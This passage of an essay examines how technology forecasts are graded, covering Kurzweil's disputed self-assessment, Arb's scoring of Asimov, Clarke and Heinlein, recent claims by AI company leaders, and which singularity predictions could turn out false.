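The two graders agree about what people were carrying in 2009, but the strict one gives three out of six, or 50%, and the lenient one gives full marks. If they treat the passage as a single prediction that is right only when every part is right, the strict grade drops to zero and the lenient grade stays at 100%.

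The strict reading is closer to what Kurzweil's readers would have understood. Armstrong gave his volunteers a helpful test, which was whether someone who believed the prediction in 1999 could have profited from it. A company that spent the next ten years making computerized earrings would not have profited.

### How many predictions a passage contains

Kurzweil counted 108 predictions where Armstrong counted 172 statements, and there is no single correct count. Dividing a passage more finely can help or hurt a forecaster, and it helps when a safe claim sits beside a bold one. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use in 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first claim false and the second true, which gives Kurzweil 50% for the passage even though the bold claim was wrong. The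 volunteer asked why these counted as two predictions, when the second seemed only to clarify the first. Another reader replied that "A, though B" asserts both A and B. That is logically correct, but it doesn't mean the two claims should earn equal marks, because predicting that local roads would still be mostly conventional took no foresight.

Splitting a prediction into separate claims lowers the score when several claims depend on one that failed. If a book predicts a device and describes three things people will do with it, and the device never appears, splitting produces four misses where Kurzweil might count one. Another commenter pointed out that splitting can also raise the score. Someone could predict that computers will get faster in laptops, in supercomputers and in a thousand other settings. These predictions would probably all succeed or fail together, but a percentage score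 counts each as an independent test.

### "Common"

Kurzweil defended several of his predictions by pointing out that the technology existed. He had written that displays built into eyeglasses would project images into the wearer's eyes, and he counted this as correct because some such systems existed. He noted that he had not predicted they would be the majority, "or even common". Luu graded a similar item on Wikipedia's list as wrong because pilots were already using head-mounted displays in 1999. The prediction must have meant more than limited use, or it would have come true before the book was published.

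Other predictions did use the word. Kurzweil wrote that three-dimensional chips, which stack layers of circuitry, would be common by 2009, and he insisted that they were. Rennie answers that they were a niche product, and cites a 2008 market survey that expected them to reach about 25% of the memory market and 6% of the rest by 2015. Kurzweil also predicted that people who spoke different languages would "commonly" use translation software on the phone. His evidence was a few smartphone apps released at the end of 2009, though he allowed that one could quibble about how common their use was.

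A commenter on Armstrong's results suspected that Kurzweil calls a thing "common" as soon as it is on sale, even if it is expensive and few people buy it. If so, the 94% he gave himself may be sincere, but it relies on definitions his readers didn't have. Armstrong's rule was that graders should interpret a word like "routinely" as a reader in 1999 would have, and give the forecaster no benefit of the doubt. He illustrated the danger of hindsight with the sentence "Two mighty towers will fall", which looks like a prediction of the September 11 attacks only to someone who already knows about them.

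### Late arrivals

The 13 "essentially correct" predictions had not come true by their date. Without them Kurzweil's count falls from 94% to 82%, so counting late predictions as correct added at most 12 points. This leniency explains even less of his disagreement with the volunteers, because Armstrong also allowed a grace period. He told the volunteers to mark a prediction true if it came true by the end of 2011, since he suspected that Kurzweil had forced many of his ideas into a ten-year format.

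Some of Kurzweil's defenders wanted more than two years of leeway. In early 2013, one commenter argued that Kurzweil had long expected solar power to reach its tipping point around 2010, that Spain had reached cost parity with the grid in 2012, and that it would be unfair to call him wrong over so small a delay. That seems fair for a reader interested in the broad direction of technology, but less so for someone deciding when to invest. Kurzweil himself says in his talks that technology businesses fail mainly because they get the timing wrong.

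### Predictions that were already true

Rennie's best example is Kurzweil's 2005 prediction that computers would "disappear" by 2010. Kurzweil added that images would be written directly to the retina and that people would interact with virtual personalities. Taken literally, this was wrong. The softer reading, which counts the chips in phones and other gadgets, is true but uninformative, because it was already true when he spoke. Microsoft had released pocket and tablet versions of Windows in 2000 and 2001, and the Treo and BlackBerry smartphones went on sale in 2002. In Rennie's view, all that remains is a claim that such devices would get smarter, smaller and more popular.

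Kurzweil predicted in 1990 that portable computers would connect to worldwide networks of libraries and databases. Praise for this prediction has a milder version of the same problem. The prediction was accurate and the change was large, from about two million people with internet access in 1990 to 124 million by 2000. But it was less original than it sounds, because France had been giving telephone subscribers free terminals for its Minitel service since 1981, and by 1987 the French were using almost three million of them to look up numbers and chat with strangers.

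Armstrong told his volunteers not to penalize triviality, because what seems obvious in hindsight may not have been obvious at the time. Under that rule, the prediction for 2019 that they rated most accurate was that "the existence of the human underclass continues as an issue". Armstrong defended it, noting that many people in 1999 expected utopian changes. Luu, by contrast, says the few predictions Kurzweil got right tended to be boring, such as continued economic growth and the spread of cochlear implants, which had been growing slowly and steadily since before the book came out. Such successes provide little evidence for Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, the theory meant to justify his bolder predictions.

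### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil told Anissimov that he favored holding futurists to account, but that reviews should be unbiased and "not subject to selection bias and myopic interpretations" of the words and of current reality. His complaint about selection is reasonable, because a list of failures alone doesn't show how many predictions were made, and seven failures out of 108 would be an excellent record. The volunteers' gradings avoid this problem because they covered every statement Armstrong found.

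The complaint about myopic readings is weaker. Rennie finds it hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's defense of the eyeglasses prediction, which rests entirely on the exact words. Kurzweil asks for a literal reading when the wording is modest and a generous one when it's ambitious. Rennie also found that the book contains both a modest and an ambitious claim about cancer. In the main text, Kurzweil suggests only that drugs called angiogenesis inhibitors, which cut off a tumor's blood supply, would help reduce cancer. In a playful dialogue elsewhere, an interviewer from the future tells him that these drugs have eliminated most forms of cancer as a major killer, and he replies that this wasn't a prediction he was willing to make. He could have cited one passage or the other whatever happened to cancer.

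Kurzweil also objected to Rennie's article. His objection began with and emphasized the word "foolproof", which an editor at the magazine had added after Rennie reviewed the text. The magazine apologized for the lapse.

Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment", because even 30% was much better than chance. When readers asked what the chance rate was, he admitted that there was no decent way to establish one. Most specific statements about the future are false, so a coin toss is the wrong comparison. A better one would be the share of the predictions that other people accepted in 1999. One commenter remembered reading the book in high school and marking in the margins which predictions seemed right. Those notes would have been a small sample of the missing data.

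### The dispute over Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

The missing baseline also matters in an argument about older futurists. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. Skeptics asked how well past thinkers had predicted the future. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky looked for an answer in the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, science fiction writers who are famous for their stories rather than for being right. He commissioned a small firm, Arb Research, to grade those predictions.

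Arb gathered 475 files, about a third of the three men's nonfiction. Its graders marked each prediction right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally set the deadline itself, using the average time span of the same author's dated predictions. The totals cover predictions for at least 30 years ahead. Karnofsky leaves the ambiguous cases out of his percentages, and the last column includes them.

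| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, without the ambiguous | Right, out of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

The way ambiguous results are counted has a larger effect on small groups of predictions. Among Asimov's difficult predictions about technology that came with dates, Arb marked five right, one wrong and four ambiguous. His success rate is 83% on Karnofsky's method, which leaves out ambiguous results, and 50% if they are included but get no credit.

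Karnofsky thinks Asimov did impressively. In 1964 Asimov expected that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, with a manned expedition in the works, and that people would read documents and books on the screens of their phones. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky rates Heinlein poorly, with one right and 16 wrong among his difficult predictions. Karnofsky was about to credit Heinlein for predicting that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, until he found another source in which Heinlein said medicine would conquer it.

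Karnofsky calls the overall record "fine". These were casual guesses with little reasoning behind them, and a good share of them came true. Researchers who forecast AI today put in thousands of hours, weigh counterarguments and state probabilities, so he expects them to do better. Even if they only match Asimov's hit rate of about 50% on hard questions, he argues, that is enough to take their forecasts seriously. He acknowledges that he has no quantitative benchmark for "fine" and that others could read the same results differently. Arb's own verdict is similar but less favorable. Leech (2022) writes in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* that the predictions "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

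Luu raises several objections:

- A near miss is a miss. Luu would leave out only the truly ambiguous cases, which would put the percentages somewhere between the last two columns of the table.
- Some of the items aren't predictions. Arb gave full marks to a passage saying that something "may well" happen, and to a string of questions about whether computers would spoil professional sports.
- Others only say that an existing trend will grow, for example that the consequences of pollution will become more apparent.
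- Arb itself notes that the predictions are "usually very vague" and that almost none name a year and a measure. Karnofsky nevertheless uses the percentages to support confidence in much more precise forecasts about AI.

Luu also accuses Karnofsky of overstating Kurzweil's accuracy by treating the 12% of verdicts that were "true" as a share of predictions, and by grouping "weakly true" with "true" and comparing them with "false" and "weakly false" combined. Luu considers any prediction that falls short of "true" to be false as written.

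Luu is right about the "may well" passage, because no outcome could have contradicted it. The claim that "weakly true" means false is less convincing, because an assessor might give that verdict to a prediction that was right in substance but imprecise in one detail. A reader trying to picture the future would want to distinguish such a prediction from a false one. Luu agrees that near misses are worth scoring but regards that as a separate exercise. Luu also concedes that the three writers would still do considerably better than Kurzweil and the other professional futurists under the stricter grading. The objections therefore lower the scores but don't show that prediction is hopeless.

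People disagree about the grades partly because they want them for different purposes. Karnofsky wants to know whether thinking about the distant future is worthwhile, and vague successes are some evidence that it is. Someone deciding whether to believe a forecast of AGI by a particular year needs a record of forecasts that specify a year, and Arb found few of those.

Karnofsky also separates accuracy from confidence. A 2002 review judged about 45% of the forecasts in *The Year 2000*, a book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, to be accurate. Luke Muehlhauser, a colleague of Karnofsky's, concluded that Kahn and Wiener were grossly overconfident, but this depends on his estimate that they were 90% to 95% sure of each forecast. Karnofsky thinks 45% may still be respectable for interesting predictions, even if Kahn and Wiener should have sounded less certain.

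Automated grading is not neutral either. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer used language models to extract and score the predictions in one newspaper article by Asimov. OpenAI's GPT-4o extracted between six and 17 predictions on different runs, and a later model, o1, extracted between 12 and 17. In a typical run, o1 extracted 15 predictions, compared with Arb's 14. Ten appeared in both lists, and seven of those received the same score. o1 omitted a space station and a return to the moon, probably because it merged them with other predictions about space. The scores were generally harsher than Arb's at first, and Spicer adjusted the instructions to bring them closer, so the agreement is less independent than it looks.

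### Whose code?

Much newer forecasts have the same problems. In March 2025 Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, that in three to six months AI would be writing 90% of the code. The percentage and the deadline are precise, but "the code" could mean all the code in the world, the code at leading technology companies, or the code at Anthropic.

If the prediction covered programmers worldwide, it almost certainly failed, since most of them had not handed 90% of their work to AI by September 2025. That October, Amodei defended it on a narrower reading, saying it was already true within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. The think tank audience that heard the prediction in March probably would not have guessed that he meant only those companies.

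Even at Anthropic, the verdict depends on how the code is counted. The company reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged, or accepted into the company's shared software, in May 2026, eight months after the deadline. If the share had passed 90%, the company would presumably have said so. But Amodei may have been counting more than merged code. The share written by AI could well be higher for code such as scripts that a researcher runs once and throws away. A grader would also have to decide who wrote a line that a model drafted and a person corrected.

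By any of these measures, AI was writing much more code than a year or two earlier. The prediction was right about the direction but badly off for programmers in general, and it counts as correct only if the forecaster picks the group after the fact.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI "research intern" by September 2026. On 6 September 2026 the company said that, by its own measurements, it had reached the goal. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It works under human direction, and people still set the research priorities.

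This definition is better than those in most AI forecasts, and it excludes the hardest part of research, deciding what to work on. But it doesn't specify how many of the tasks the system must complete or how much help it may have. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in over half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. A lenient grader could count those tasks as successes because human interns need help too, while a strict one could count them as near misses because the goal was an *automated* intern.

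OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and announced the result. The announcement may still be true, and the company has evidence that outsiders lack. But OpenAI has products to sell, and Kurzweil's record suggests how generous an interested grader can be. He scored his predictions for 2009 more than 50 points higher than the first volunteers who graded the same book did, and IEEE Spectrum pointed out that Singularity University, which sold courses, depended on the credibility of his vision. An outside test would need a list of tasks that OpenAI hadn't chosen, with a pass rate and a limit on human help set before the system started work. A test of OpenAI's next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, will need the same conditions.

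## Which singularity predictions could turn out false

Nobody can grade Kurzweil's prediction of the singularity itself until 2045, but readers can already ask what would show it to be wrong. Writers have used the word "singularity" for at least three things, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

### Three meanings of one word

One meaning of "singularity" is an intelligence explosion, which the mathematician I. J. Good described in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, its successor could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

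Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, used "singularity" to mean a point beyond which prediction fails. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he expected technology to produce superhuman intelligence and called this a point where "our models must be discarded". He reported that science fiction writers, who try to describe specific futures, already felt "an opaque wall across the future".

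Kurzweil (2005), in *A singularity q + a*, extrapolated exponential trends in computing to 2045, when he predicted machine intelligence would bring a "profound and disruptive transformation in human capability".

Eliezer Yudkowsky separated these three schools in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He treats Vinge's as the original meaning of the word, and thinks the mild versions of all three support one another while the strong versions conflict. For example, someone who extends today's hardware trend past the arrival of superhuman AI to 2099 assumes both that superhuman minds won't speed the trend up and that people can foresee what those minds will do.

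Vinge kept the dates separate from the concept. In *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), the economist Robin Hanson tried to hold an email debate to Vinge's own meaning of "singularity", but gave up. He concluded that Vinge just meant "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that Vinge's opinions about how soon and how fast were not part of the idea. The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a related problem in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 1998). If superhuman intelligence arrived and progress became extremely fast, but people could still predict much of what followed, would that mean there was no singularity, or that Vinge had misdescribed it? Unless forecasters settle this beforehand, they can pick whichever answer suits them.

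Each meaning does have a dated version that observations could contradict:

| Meaning | Dated version | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Good: an ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not, within the twentieth century | No such machine by the end of 2000 |
| Horizon | Vinge: superhuman intelligence within thirty years of March 1993, and no useful prediction beyond it | No superhuman intelligence by the end of March 2023, or detailed forecasts of the aftermath that come true |
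| Accelerating change | Kurzweil: the machine intelligence created in 2045 is a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005 | A smaller figure in 2045 |

Good's date passed without an ultraintelligent machine. He had only called it more probable than not, so the miss is evidence against his forecast but doesn't strictly refute it. Nor does it affect his main argument, that an explosion would follow *if* people built such a machine. Refuting that would require an undisputed ultraintelligent machine whose successors failed to improve any faster. Good didn't say how long to wait for faster improvement before concluding that the argument had failed.

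Yudkowsky defines an explosion more exactly, as a process in which each improvement in intelligence triggers an average of *r* further improvements of similar size, with *r* greater than 1. If *r* is 0.9, one improvement leads to 0.9 more, those lead to 0.81, and the total approaches 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten improvements, as the process dies out. If *r* is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone produces about 117 improvements, and the rounds keep growing until they hit a physical limit. Machines that help to improve machines are evidence that *r* is above zero, but not that it is above 1.

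A recent refinement makes the idea of an intelligence explosion harder to refute as a whole. Forethought's *three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes an explosion driven by better software alone, one that also needs AI to improve chip technology, and one that needs AI to improve chip production as well. These distinctions are sensible, but if the software version failed, an advocate could still expect one of the others. Forecasters should therefore say which version they expect and by what date.

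### "Eventually" and "never"

"There will be a singularity" is unfalsifiable because, like "AGI will arrive", it gives no date. Human extinction would refute it, but nobody would be left to check the prediction. "There will never be a singularity" could be refuted by a singularity, but no number of years without one could prove it.

Predictions that a singularity will or won't happen can be checked if they include a date. At the end of 2045, people will be able to tell whether "a singularity by 2045" or "no singularity by 2045" was correct, if they agree on what a singularity is. But even if there has been no singularity by then, the undated prediction that one will happen could still be true, and a forecaster who made both predictions can keep defending the undated one.

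Vinge's essay argues that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will," because the economic and military advantages of automation are too great for governments to stop it. This is a substantial argument about competition, but as a forecast it is close to unfalsifiable. If no singularity has occurred by 2200, a defender can say that it was never possible or that it hasn't happened yet.

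Vinge described what failure would look like more carefully than most singularity writers. In 1993 he wrote that if neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work. In *Technological Singularity*, a later reprint of the essay, Vinge (1993) adds a stronger objection, that people might build the hardware but never manage to organize it into a superhuman mind. He half-jokingly proposes a law that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Under that law, each tenfold gain in hardware would add the same amount of effectiveness, so going from a thousand times today's power to a million times would help only as much as the first thousandfold gain.

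Vinge's *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007) lists symptoms that would suggest the singularity is not coming: large software projects fail more often and more spectacularly, buyers lose interest in faster chips, manufacturers slow down, and by 2040 puzzled nerds in old people's homes are asking where the singularity is. Most of these symptoms have no dates or thresholds, so they are too vague to serve as resolution criteria, but readers can still watch for them.

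In the 1998 debate, Vinge sorted the possible futures into a hard takeoff, a soft takeoff and a null case, in which the singularity "doesn't happen (or is not recognizable)". If a singularity could be unrecognizable, observers couldn't tell whether one had happened, and even the prediction "no singularity by 2045" would be untestable.

### The exact forecasts of early AI

The habit of making vague forecasts about machine intelligence developed after the field began. Several of its founders predicted specific achievements by specific dates, and they were wrong.

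In 1957 Herbert Simon, speaking also for his colleague Allen Newell, made four predictions for the next ten years. One was that a digital computer would be the world's chess champion "unless the rules bar it from competition", and another was that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem (Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). In an email to a philosopher, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), Simon confirms that he made the predictions at a meeting in 1957 and published them with Newell in 1958.

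The chess prediction is a good one by the standards of this subject because it has a definite event and a deadline that anyone could check. It was wrong by about thirty years, since a computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. The clause about rules could have excused a miss, but it made no difference because no program in 1967 was near championship strength.

A third prediction by Simon was less exact. He said that a computer would write music that critics accept as having "considerable aesthetic value" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016). He had told the same audience that a competent judge already found the ILLIAC computer's music aesthetically interesting, so a lenient grader might have counted the prediction as true on the day Simon made it.

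Simon's best-known forecast is that machines would be capable "within twenty years" of doing any work that a man can do. Writers often date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960, so the deadline was either 1980 or 1985. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the passage goes on to list jobs in which people would keep a comparative advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. This context softens the economic claim, but people could keep a comparative advantage even if machines could do every job, since they would specialize in whatever machines did least well. Simon's sentence begins "Technologically", and read as a claim about what machines would be able to do, it was specific and false.

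Marvin Minsky's record contains one forecast that he probably never made. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being. People still cite this as the classic example of AI hype. Muehlhauser gives several reasons to doubt it:

- Two histories of the field report that Minsky denied the quotation at the time and wrote a rebuttal. In a later interview he called it "made up".
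- Bert Raphael, who spent a lot of time with the reporter, recalled that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or out of context, and that the reporter described demonstrations he had never seen.
- The article misspells the name of the robot it is about, calls Alan Turing "Ronald", and claims that a machine which could barely manage a straight corridor could travel about the moon for months.

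The *Life* quotation therefore shouldn't count against Minsky, and his own publications are enough to judge his predictions by. In 1961 he wrote that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", which commits him to little. In 1967 he was "convinced" that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". Even if a generation is a generous 35 years, the deadline was 2002, and the problem had not been substantially solved by then.

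Good gave more dates than any of them. In 1959 he guessed 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", a range from about 1972 to 1989, if people did it within a century at all. Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at greater expense, one with that of a baby, and then educating it to design its own successor. Muehlhauser quotes Good's date for this, 1978, and a cost of $10^(8.7 ± 1.0), or roughly $50 million to $5 billion. By 1970 Good had moved his date to 1994, plus or minus ten years, a range that ended in 2004.

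The roboticist Hans Moravec's prediction is harder to grade. Vinge reports that most participants at a 1992 workshop shared Moravec's estimate that computers were ten to forty years from matching the raw power of the human brain, which means 2002 to 2032 if counted from the workshop. The dates are clear, but the target depends on how much a brain computes. One minority at the workshop thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, while another suspected they might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If hardware doubles in power every year, that disagreement alone moves the date by about 23 years. Matching the brain's raw power would also not, by itself, show that anyone could build a mind.

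Some people at the time were more careful. In 1960 the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. He expected people and computers to work together for perhaps fifteen years before then, but wrote that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

The failed forecasts were useful because they were specific enough to check. Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, so anyone could see in 1967 that progress was slower than they had thought. Muehlhauser finds that many experts in the field learned this lesson, and that few of them talked about human-level AI as a medium-term prospect after about 1973.

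### Vinge's two deadlines

In his 1993 essay, Vinge made two predictions about timing that deserve different verdicts today. He predicted in the abstract that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", and in the main text that they would actually create it in that time. He presented the essay on 30 and 31 March 1993, so both deadlines fell at the end of March 2023.

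The prediction in the main text failed, since nobody could plausibly point to a greater-than-human intelligence at that date. The abstract's prediction is a little harder to prove false. If the methods behind the language models of early 2023 eventually lead to superhuman intelligence, a defender could argue that people already had "the means" and lacked only the money and computers to use them. But the same argument could stretch "means" to include the invention of the transistor.

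Vinge then noted a friend's remark that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. To avoid a relative date that could keep moving later, he added that he would be surprised if the event occurred "before 2005 or after 2030". That prediction is still open, and whether it can be proved false depends on how unlikely he thought other dates were. An event he gave a 10% chance would surprise him without proving him wrong.

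The reprint shows why he was right to give calendar years. It keeps the words "during the next 30 years" and adds a 2003 comment that the range still seems reasonable. A reader who counted thirty years from the comment would get 2033, but the explicit range still ends in 2030. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) similarly argued for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century, a period with about seven years left.

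Even deciding whether the singularity came after 2030 requires a judgment about what counts as the singularity. One of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence was computer interfaces so intimate that users "may reasonably be considered superhumanly intelligent". In 1993, he thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. A defender of his prediction could use that to claim that the singularity came early. Vinge clearly meant something far larger, but his definition sets no threshold.

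### What would refute 2045

Part of Kurzweil's prediction is a number. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the calculation in his book:

1. All living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ computations per second.
2. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy about 10²⁶ computations per second.
3. The world will be spending about $10¹² a year on computing, which is 10⁹ times $1,000.
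4. The computers built in one year will therefore perform about 10³⁵ computations per second, a billion times the human total.

If the computers built in 2045 perform 10³⁰ computations per second, this claim will be false. The claim is also demanding. On the same reconstruction, $1,000 buys only about 10¹⁷ computations per second in the early 2030s and must buy 10²⁶ by 2045. That is a billionfold improvement in at most fifteen years, or a doubling every six months. Kurzweil's question-and-answer piece describes a doubling about every year and a billionfold gain in thirty years. He expects the pace to quicken, which may explain the difference.

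The other part of the prediction is that this will be the singularity, and the billionfold figure doesn't help test that claim. AI Impacts finds it unclear why a billion times human intelligence should mark an event. Kurzweil expects the world to produce computing power equal to all of humanity's every year from the early 2030s, but he says this won't be profound enough to count. No measurement shows why the threshold should be a billion rather than one or a thousand. Elsewhere in the piece, he defines the singularity as the point where progress becomes so fast that unenhanced people can't follow it. That might not happen even if the hardware arrives on time, or it could happen with far less hardware.

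Some of Kurzweil's predictions can be checked before 2045, his date for the singularity. He called it "conservative" to expect effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s, and neuroscientists don't have them. This does little to weaken his 2045 prediction, since AI researchers have made a lot of progress without copying the brain. His prediction of human-level hardware and software by the end of the 2020s is a more serious test, because his later dates depend on it.

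The predicted event has changed somewhat, though it is still set for 2045. The publisher's description of a later book by Kurzweil says that in 2045 people will connect their brains to AI and enhance their intelligence "a millionfold", and adds, "This is the Singularity." The earlier prediction was of machines a billion times more powerful than humanity, which is a different measure from a millionfold gain for people who merge with machines. Anyone grading the prediction will have to choose between the two.

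### Popper on what nobody can know yet

Popper had an argument that seems to rule out singularity forecasts altogether. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, a 1957 book against the idea that history follows predictable laws, he reasoned roughly as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
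3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history, so far as it depends on that growth.

The argument is valid and its opening premise is hard to deny, so its soundness depends on the premise that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. Popper defends that premise by arguing that people can't know today what they will only discover tomorrow. Anyone who predicts a theory in full detail already has the theory. For example, a forecaster who completely described general relativity in 1900 would have discovered it then.

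This works for the content of a discovery, but much less well for the fact that someone will make one. Simon and Newell could predict a champion chess program without knowing how it would work, and they were eventually right. A drug company can likewise estimate how many of its hundred projects will produce a treatment without knowing which molecules will succeed.

Kurzweil concedes that nobody can predict a single project, but he compares technology to a gas, whose overall pressure is predictable even though the path of each molecule is not. The comparison is reasonable for the price of computing, which many independent efforts have pushed down for decades. It is weaker for the step from computing to intelligence. Chess programs already existed in 1957, and the question was how soon they would improve. Forecasters have no trend comparable to the price of computing for estimating how many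 insights still separate today's machines from an intelligence explosion, or whether one of them is missing altogether. Popper's argument doesn't make dates impossible to forecast, but it suggests being less confident about those that depend on an idea nobody has had.

The same argument applies to pessimists who say researchers will never find a way to build a superhuman mind, because that is also a prediction about the growth of knowledge.

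### What anyone can forecast beyond the horizon

Under Vinge's definition of the singularity, forecasting becomes much harder for the period after the event. He wrote in 2007 that what follows is as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm", and that this makes long-term thinking impractical "almost by definition". If he is right, nobody can reasonably forecast that the singularity will lead to cured diseases, mass unemployment or human extinction. Yet Vinge made such a forecast himself when he wrote that "the human era will be ended" shortly after the event. In the 1998 debate he admitted, with a smiley, that he speculates about the aftermath despite having acknowledged that he has no business doing so.

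Yudkowsky illustrates the strong form of the claim with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To predict its moves, one would have had to play at its level. That is true, but Deep Blue played so well that a beginner could easily have predicted losing to it, even without being able to predict its moves.

Hal Finney, a programmer who took part in the debate, argued that a butterfly can't begin to understand people, yet by avoiding large animals it successfully predicts our behavior at the only level of detail it needs. Bostrom noted that Vinge's claim is very strong, since it means that we can't know anything about the post-singularity world, and that anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well. He predicted that the resulting superintelligence would expand into space in a sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.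 He also thought that its makers' values would largely determine what it did, so someone who knew those values could predict a good deal about the outcome.

These forecasts are broad and nobody can check them yet, but they show how the horizon claim could turn out false. People could write down detailed predictions now, and the claim would be false if a good share of them held after superhuman machines arrived. Vinge's milder 1998 wording, that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable", would probably still be consistent with that result.

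Kurzweil only sometimes treats the singularity as a horizon we can't see past. In an interview that the NZ Herald carried, he says we can't anticipate what something millions of times more powerful than the brain will do. But in 2005 he compared the singularity to a black hole, which physicists understand fairly well without having been inside one. Either view is defensible, but a forecaster who holds both can predict paradise and still say the details are unknowable when someone asks for them. Anders Sandberg, a writer on human enhancement whom the novelist Damien Broderick quotes in the 1998 comments, complained that many discussions stop at "we cannot predict anything", much as religious ones stop at the will of God.

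### Claims that it has already begun

Some recent claims avoid the problem of dates by placing the event in the present. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Physicists say a traveler who crosses the event horizon of a large black hole notices nothing special at the time, so the metaphor implies, perhaps unintentionally, that people might not notice the singularity as it begins.

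Vinge anticipated this difficulty in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), where he described a soft takeoff as one that takes years, perhaps with its exact beginning and end "a matter of debate". His 2003 additions to the essay allow a soft takeoff decades or even more than a century, compared with a few hundred hours for a hard takeoff. If a soft takeoff may last a century and nobody can say when it starts, nothing that happens in the 2020s or 2030s could show that Altman's June 2025 claim was wrong.

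Others date the beginning much earlier. Damien Sullivan argued in the 1998 debate that the singularity had "happened already", since language, money, writing and law let companies design things that no single person understands, such as a Boeing 747. Vinge recalled someone at a 1982 AI conference saying that a version of it had happened centuries ago. Sullivan's argument is quite good, which makes "singularity" a less useful term. If a definition fits both the joint-stock company and a data center full of AI researchers, readers learn very little from hearing that the singularity has begun.

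In September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei made the narrower claim that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". This has more content than Altman's sentence because it specifies a mechanism. The claim is plainly true in a weak sense, since AI systems write much of the code at the companies that build them. In Yudkowsky's terms, *r* is above zero. Readers who have heard of the intelligence explosion will probably take Amodei to mean that *r* is near or above one, but they can't tell from "starting to" whether he does.

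A paper by more than 20 researchers, which Exame covered the same month, comes closer to a checkable forecast. According to Exame, it cites tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. The date and project length are specific. If AI hasn't automated such projects by then, the extrapolations will have been wrong, but the researchers won't have been, because "tentative", "suggesting" and "could" hedge the claim.

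Anthropic, Amodei's company, has a threshold of a sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI, which could show whether such a process is under way. Progress at last year's speed would clearly not meet it. Three things still need fixing before an outsider could apply it.

- The measure and the baseline. A doubling of benchmark scores per year and a doubling of useful discoveries per year are very different achievements.
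- How long "sustained" is. One good quarter after a new model shouldn't count, and two years probably should.
- How to tell what is due to AI. If a company doubles its pace while also tripling its chips and its staff, AI may have contributed most of the gain or very little.

The threshold is also lower than it may sound. In the simple series above, people contribute one unit of progress and AI multiplies it to 1/(1 − *r*), which is two when *r* is 0.5. So AI could permanently double the pace of research while the feedback remained well short of an explosion. Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced that it has crossed the threshold. Such an announcement would be good evidence of a large change but weak evidence of a singularity in Good's sense.

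Altman could have made his sentence testable by adding what must happen if it is true. Using the terms of the bet between MacAskill and Moll, he could have written, "The takeoff has started, and if the US economy hasn't grown by 15% in a single year by the end of 2033, I was wrong." He might reasonably reply that a gentle singularity needn't show up in growth figures so soon, but then he would have to say where it would show up.

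### The same test for skeptics

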